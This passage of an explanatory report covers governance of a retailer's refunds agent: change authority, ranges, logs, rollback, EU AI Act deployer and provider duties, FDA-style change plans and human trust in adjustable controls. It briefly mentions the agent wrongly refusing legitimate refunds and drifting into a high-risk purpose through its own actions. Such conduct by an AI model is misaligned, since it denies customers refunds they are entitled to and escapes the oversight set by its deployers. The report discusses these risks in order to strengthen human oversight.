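| The team leader and a second person | The cut-off for late returns, the wording of refund instructions, worked examples in policy articles | A cut-off of 37 to 51 days; new wording must pass the usual evaluations |
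| The same two people, after legal or security review | The €100 limit, new tools or data, a different model, fine-tuning, an optimiser's access, any new purpose | None; each change needs its own review |
| Nobody in the firm | The laboratory's fixed rules, customers' legal rights, the notice that they are dealing with AI | None |

Tone is in the first row only because its range is narrow. An instruction to be warm can make a model less accurate, so someone should test each tone on requests like the bereaved customer's before the team leader can choose it.

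The last row includes legal rights that a returns policy cannot reduce. EU consumer law gives online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases and sets a minimum guarantee for faulty goods. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI (SCL, *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*, 2026). A team leader can change the agent's style to make it sound more human, but cannot tell it to pose as a human clerk.

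The second person should not have the same target as the first. If both have bonuses tied to refund costs, neither loses anything when wrongful refusals rise. For the same reason, nobody who edits the refund rules should also control the labelled requests or the grader.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a similar separation for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. The code divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the retailer, the head of customer service could own the risk of wrongful refusals, an analyst could monitor it, internal audit could check their work, and the board could oversee all of them. The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor, for instance,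 needs access to the agent's traces.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organisational chart is not an oversight control and calls for a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The retailer could name its returns manager as the reviewer, let her switch off the agent's refusals, and require her to do so if the sampled rate of wrongful refusals passes 3%.

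### Ranges, logs, reversals and expiry dates

An approved range lets people make small changes without a full review. To set the range for the cut-off, the retailer could replay last month's requests at 37, 44 and 51 days and check that every guard measure stays within its limit. Without a range, moving the cut-off by two days before a holiday would need the same review as a new payment tool, and busy staff would be tempted to skip it. A range also catches typing errors, such as 440 instead of 44, which would otherwise make the payment code allow almost any late return.

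Changes to settings that are safe separately may not be safe together. Suppose staff have 130 hours a month for the agent's cases. Lowering the payment limit from €100 to €50 would raise their work from 50 hours to 125, and the exception for five-year customers would raise it from 50 to 60. Staff could handle either change alone, but if no request falls into both groups, the two together would need 135 hours. The retailer therefore needs a limit on total staff hours as well as a range for each setting.

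A change log records who changed what, when and why. Without one, the retailer could spend weeks separating the effects of three overlapping edits, as Anthropic had to with Claude Code. The log also has to be linked to the agent's actions. According to Help Net Security, Cequence sells a credential that combines the agent's identity, the user's identity and the permissions of the agent's role, so that a company can trace each tool call to all three. That would show on whose behalf the agent paid a refund, but not which instructions it was following, so the retailer should add the configuration's version number to every trace.

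Reversing a change should require less authority than making it. Any member of the team on duty should be able to restore the last approved version, even if moving to a new one takes two people. Otherwise an employee who notices false refusals on a Saturday has to wait until a manager is back on Monday, while the agent handles some 600 more requests. The person reversing a change should restore the prompt and the code together. If they brought back the old generous prompt but left the 44-day gate in place, the agent would promise refunds that the payment code then blocked.

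An expiry date makes a temporary rule lapse unless someone renews it. The sentence about long-standing customers had no expiry date, and it was still affecting refunds long after the growth strategy had ended. Expiry is also risky, since a holiday rule that lapses on 24 December would leave the agent refusing returned gifts on the 27th. The log should name the setting that takes over when a rule expires, and the owner should get a warning a couple of weeks ahead. For permissions, the stricter value should take over.

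### The EU AI Act after deployment

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which it defines mostly by their purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists the areas in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system can be high-risk under that annex only if its intended purpose is among the uses listed there. Ordinary retail refunds are not listed, so the retailer can tune its refusal rule without taking on the high-risk duties.

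That could change without any new software. If the retailer's managers added a line to the prompt asking the agent to rate the clerks who review its cases, the agent could come under the strictest rules. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) includes performance management among the high-risk purposes. Having a manager confirm each rating would not help, because human involvement does not affect the classification.

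The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already in service by then must meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A large enough adjustment to a private company's older system could therefore end its exemption.

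#### What a deployer must do

The Act calls an organisation that uses a system its deployer, and generally treats whoever developed the system, or had it developed, as its provider. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
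- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them

For tuning, the first duty matters most. The provider's instructions work somewhat like an approved range, and a deployer that stays within them is fairly safe.

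#### When tuning makes the deployer a provider

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The clerk-rating agent would fall under the last of these.

A substantial modification is a change made to a system after it has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system meets those requirements.

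*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the tool to pick existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, through an interface the vendor supplied, it is unclear whether that counts. The paper was written for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some members gave support or input.

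The new cut-off is arguably a substantial change because it affects who gets an interview and may affect some groups more than others. On the other hand, the vendor built the interface so that customers could change these numbers. If the vendor tested the whole range and documented the results, it foresaw the change. A buyer should therefore ask which values the vendor's assessment covered before changing any of them.

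Schnurr's list of changes that may affect a system's risks also includes system prompts that unlock new capabilities, different safety thresholds and new arrangements for human oversight. He wants guidance that exempts routine updates, since companies might otherwise avoid improving their systems. But small updates can add up. Ten one-day cuts would reduce the refunds agent's cut-off from 44 days to 34, although no single cut would attract attention. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether such a series amounts to a substantial modification. The retailer could run the same check on its own log.

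The test works less well for agents built on general-purpose systems, which usually have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. An agent may also drift into a high-risk purpose through its own actions, without anyone deciding that it should. Schnurr says that Article 25's rule on changed purposes is not well suited to this. A company that fine-tunes a model may also become the provider of a new model. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that the Commission set high thresholds for this, based on computing power, and expects few companies to cross them.

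A company that becomes a provider has to manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare conformity and register the system. The original provider must normally help by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But it does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignored such a clause could become responsible for a system whose workings it cannot document.

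#### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in its first assessment and documented them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* describes such learning as automatic adaptation, which could plausibly cover an agent that learns from stored cases, but not a manager who edits a rule. The manager's edit can still avoid a new assessment if the provider foresaw it, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes foreseen changes.

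The 2026 regulation also amended Article 43, and the Service Desk warns that its copy of the article shows the older wording. The clause postponing the high-risk duties does not mention the section containing Article 43. This should matter little in practice, since there is not much to assess before the requirements apply.

Schnurr points out that releasing an updated high-risk system gradually, to some users first, might legally count either as development or as deployment of a modified system. The Act's regulated route for testing such systems in real conditions includes a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved, so a company tuning its hiring tool could not simply copy the retailer's even split of customers.

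### Approving a range beforehand

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for changes to medical devices. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

1. a description of the changes it intends to make
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results each change must achieve
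3. an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they might affect one another

If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

The FDA reviews the plan before any change takes place, whereas under the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body, so a company may end up approving its own range. This makes the European route quicker, but the reliability of the range then depends on the company's own tests.

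Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate after surgery. The alarm has tighter thresholds for patients with high estimated risk. An update improves the estimates for elderly patients and stays within its plan, but the alarm may get worse because its makers tested it on the old estimates. Similarly, a stricter refunds agent could send many more complaints to a complaints agent that nobody had tested on them.

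#### A tone setting and a tighter refusal rule

The table applies these rules to a change of tone and to a stricter rule for refusing people. Neither the high-risk rules nor the FDA's plans cover refunds, so the second row uses Schnurr's hiring tool and the third is based on a hypothetical plan like the FDA's for the retailer.

| Regime | More formal letters | A tighter rule |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own authority | The team leader chooses a tested tone | Two people can move the cut-off from 44 days to 37; anything stricter needs new tests and approval |
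| The AI Act, for a hiring tool | Probably not substantial if the ranking and the information in the letters stay the same | Uncertain when the tool rejects more applicants; it depends on what the provider assessed |
| An FDA-style plan | Needs only a check that the content is unchanged | Suits a plan with a fixed range, a replay at both ends and a 3% limit on wrongful refusals |

The tighter rule benefits most from advance approval, because it is easy to state as a number and can do real harm. Tone is harder to define in a plan and usually less worth the paperwork.

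### Legal ceilings on agency

Existing rules regulate what a system is for. Boddy and Joseph would also regulate how agentic it is, using their proposed sliders for how rigidly, independently and persistently an agent acts. They suggest that regulators could require tests of high-risk agents before deployment, like crash tests for cars, and cap agency at lower levels in sensitive fields. Insurers could charge more for agents with greater agency. The law could also set a maximum level of agency for any agent that is developed or deployed, similar to emission standards.

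Limiting an agent's independence is attractive because the limit would apply whatever the agent ended up doing, whereas a law based on intended purposes is hard to apply to an agent that drifts into a high-risk purpose. The limits could also differ by dimension. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might need high persistence, for reliability, but little independence.

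But a legal limit needs a measurement that inspectors and companies can both trust. The sliders are untested, and adjusting one might lower the measured value without changing how the agent behaves. An agent's persistence also depends partly on its harness. If the harness restarts the model after every failure, the agent will be persistent even if the model gives up easily, and a probe inside the model might not detect this. Inspectors would also need access to the model's activations, which requires the laboratory's cooperation if the model is rented.

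An agent can also cause harm with little agency. For example, it needs only one sentence, and no persistence, to tell a customer that her guarantee has expired.

For now, limits on permissions are a better basis for law. A regulator could cap the payments an agent may make without approval, and an inspector could test the cap by asking the agent for a €140 refund. Such a cap would not address every risk that worries Boddy and Joseph, but it requires no new science.

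### The people at the controls

Settings also affect the people who use them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave people forecasting tasks and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. How much they could modify the forecasts made little difference. Those who could modify them were also more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were.

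In that experiment the extra trust was useful because the algorithm forecast better than most people. It can be a problem when the software is less reliable. A manager who can move a cut-off by a week may feel more confident in all the agent's decisions, including those about faulty kettles, which the cut-off does not affect.

A control can please its users without working. In *The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 study, Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a social media feed with settings for what it showed. Participants were more satisfied when they had settings, whether the settings worked or changed the feed at random. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves. Managers could easily react the same way to a leniency slider, since a single refund decision shows very little about whether the slider had any effect.

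Later work on agents suggests that involving people does not reliably correct misplaced trust. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people work with a language model agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. People and the agent worked well together when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But participants easily trusted plausible-looking plans that were wrong.

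These experiments used forecasts, news feeds and simulated errands, and none followed managers who tune an agent for months. Managers can get feedback that the participants lacked, if somebody collects it. The retailer can show the measured effect of each setting beside the control, for example "moving from 44 to 37 days stopped 350 refunds in last month's replay". It can also ask team leaders to write down their predictions before each replay. If their predictions about a setting are still no better than guesses after several attempts, the retailer should take that setting out of the first row of its table and require a second person for any change to it.
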